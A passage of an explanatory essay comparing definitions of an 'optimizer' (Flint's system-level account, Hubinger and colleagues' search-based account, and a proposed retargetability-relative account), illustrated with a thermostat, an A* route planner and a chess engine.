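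Defining an optimizer by its retargetability can also be too broad. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on Wentworth's post, gives the example of a standard formula for fitting a line to data. It returns the best answer to any of a broad range of problems without ever considering an alternative. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose and weigh options.

### Two definitions without retargetability

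Flint defines optimization by what a whole system tends to do. In *The ground of optimization*, builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint form an optimizing system, because they will finish the house even if someone removes a few walls overnight. Retargetability is one of three measures of such systems. The others are robustness (how much disturbance the system can absorb) and duality (how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it changes). A tree scores well on robustness and badly on duality, since no separate part of it makes the rest grow.

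By this definition, neither a domain model nor a planner that only prints a plan is an optimizing system. Shakey was an optimizing system when it went round the box the researchers had put in its way. The van that ran out of fuel was not, because it had no tendency to recover. The definition therefore measures success in the real world and needs no assumption about who wrote the model.

The definition's breadth is a drawback. Critics point out that it would count bread in a toaster as optimizing for being toasted, because the bread tends towards that state wherever we move it inside the slot. It would also count a starving animal as optimizing for thinness, even while the animal desperately looks for food. One reviewer wanted to add learning to the definition, worried that theories of AI risk would otherwise also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming.

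Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms fit this definition, but a bottle cap does not because it runs no search, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle. (Flint also excludes bottle caps, but because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.) Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he and his co-authors had defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way", while acknowledging that the concept is notoriously hard to define.

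This definition counts the chess program as an optimizer whether or not it could learn Go, because the program searches for moves that score well. But an explicit objective may be hard to change, as it is in MuZero. Hubinger and colleagues use people as an example of optimizers, but the definition may exclude people if no part of the brain explicitly stores a single objective. They acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

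### A relative definition

The idea of retargetability is worth keeping if we say what stays fixed. A system is an optimizer relative to a world model and a class of goals if someone can easily give it any goal in the class without changing the model, and it will then achieve that goal reasonably well wherever the model is accurate. The model may be explicit or built into the system's rules as an assumption. "Easily" can refer to labour, computation or data, so a full description also states what retargeting requires and what replacing the model would require.

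The table applies the three definitions to a thermostat that controls a heater, a route planner that uses A* and a conventional chess engine.

| System | Flint | Hubinger and colleagues | Relative definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No, because it does not search | Yes, for temperatures the heater can maintain |
| Route planner | Only if a driver follows the route and corrects mistakes | Yes | Yes, for destinations on its map |
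| Chess engine | Yes, while it is playing opponents it can beat | Yes | Yes, for winning under the rules of chess |

Retargeting the thermostat takes only a turn of its dial, but its goal can only be a temperature. Its rule is to switch on the connected device when the room is too cold. The thermostat contains no description of a heater, but its rule works only if the device warms the room. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will make a cold room colder. This is a domain change, and someone has to reverse the rule.

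The route planner accepts far more goals, but a new goal may also require a small change to the heuristic, *h*. If the destination is 60 kilometres away in a straight line and the user wants the shortest route, *h* is 60 kilometres. If the user wants the quickest route and no road allows more than 120 kilometres per hour, *h* should be 60/120, or half an hour. A* is guaranteed to find the best route only if *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, so a programmer who left *h* at 60 while measuring the journey in hours could get a slow route. One division corrects the error. Avoiding tolls takes one more instruction if the map records them; otherwise, someone has to survey the roads.

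For the chess engine, the size of the class depends on how well we require it to play. The class may contain little besides winning if we require full-strength play, but if we accept weak play, it also includes keeping pawns, losing on purpose and many other aims that the rules can express. Go is outside the class at any standard of play.

The relative definition has its own weakness, because almost anything is an optimizer relative to a narrow enough class of goals. A bottle cap, for example, qualifies for the class whose only goal is keeping water in. The definition is therefore informative only if we state the size of the class, and it makes being an optimizer a matter of degree. It also counts the enormous table of actions as an optimizer, since the table would supply actions for every goal in its class without searching. That classification is right for predicting what a system will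 do when its goal changes, but wrong for opening up a network and redirecting its search, because the table has no search.
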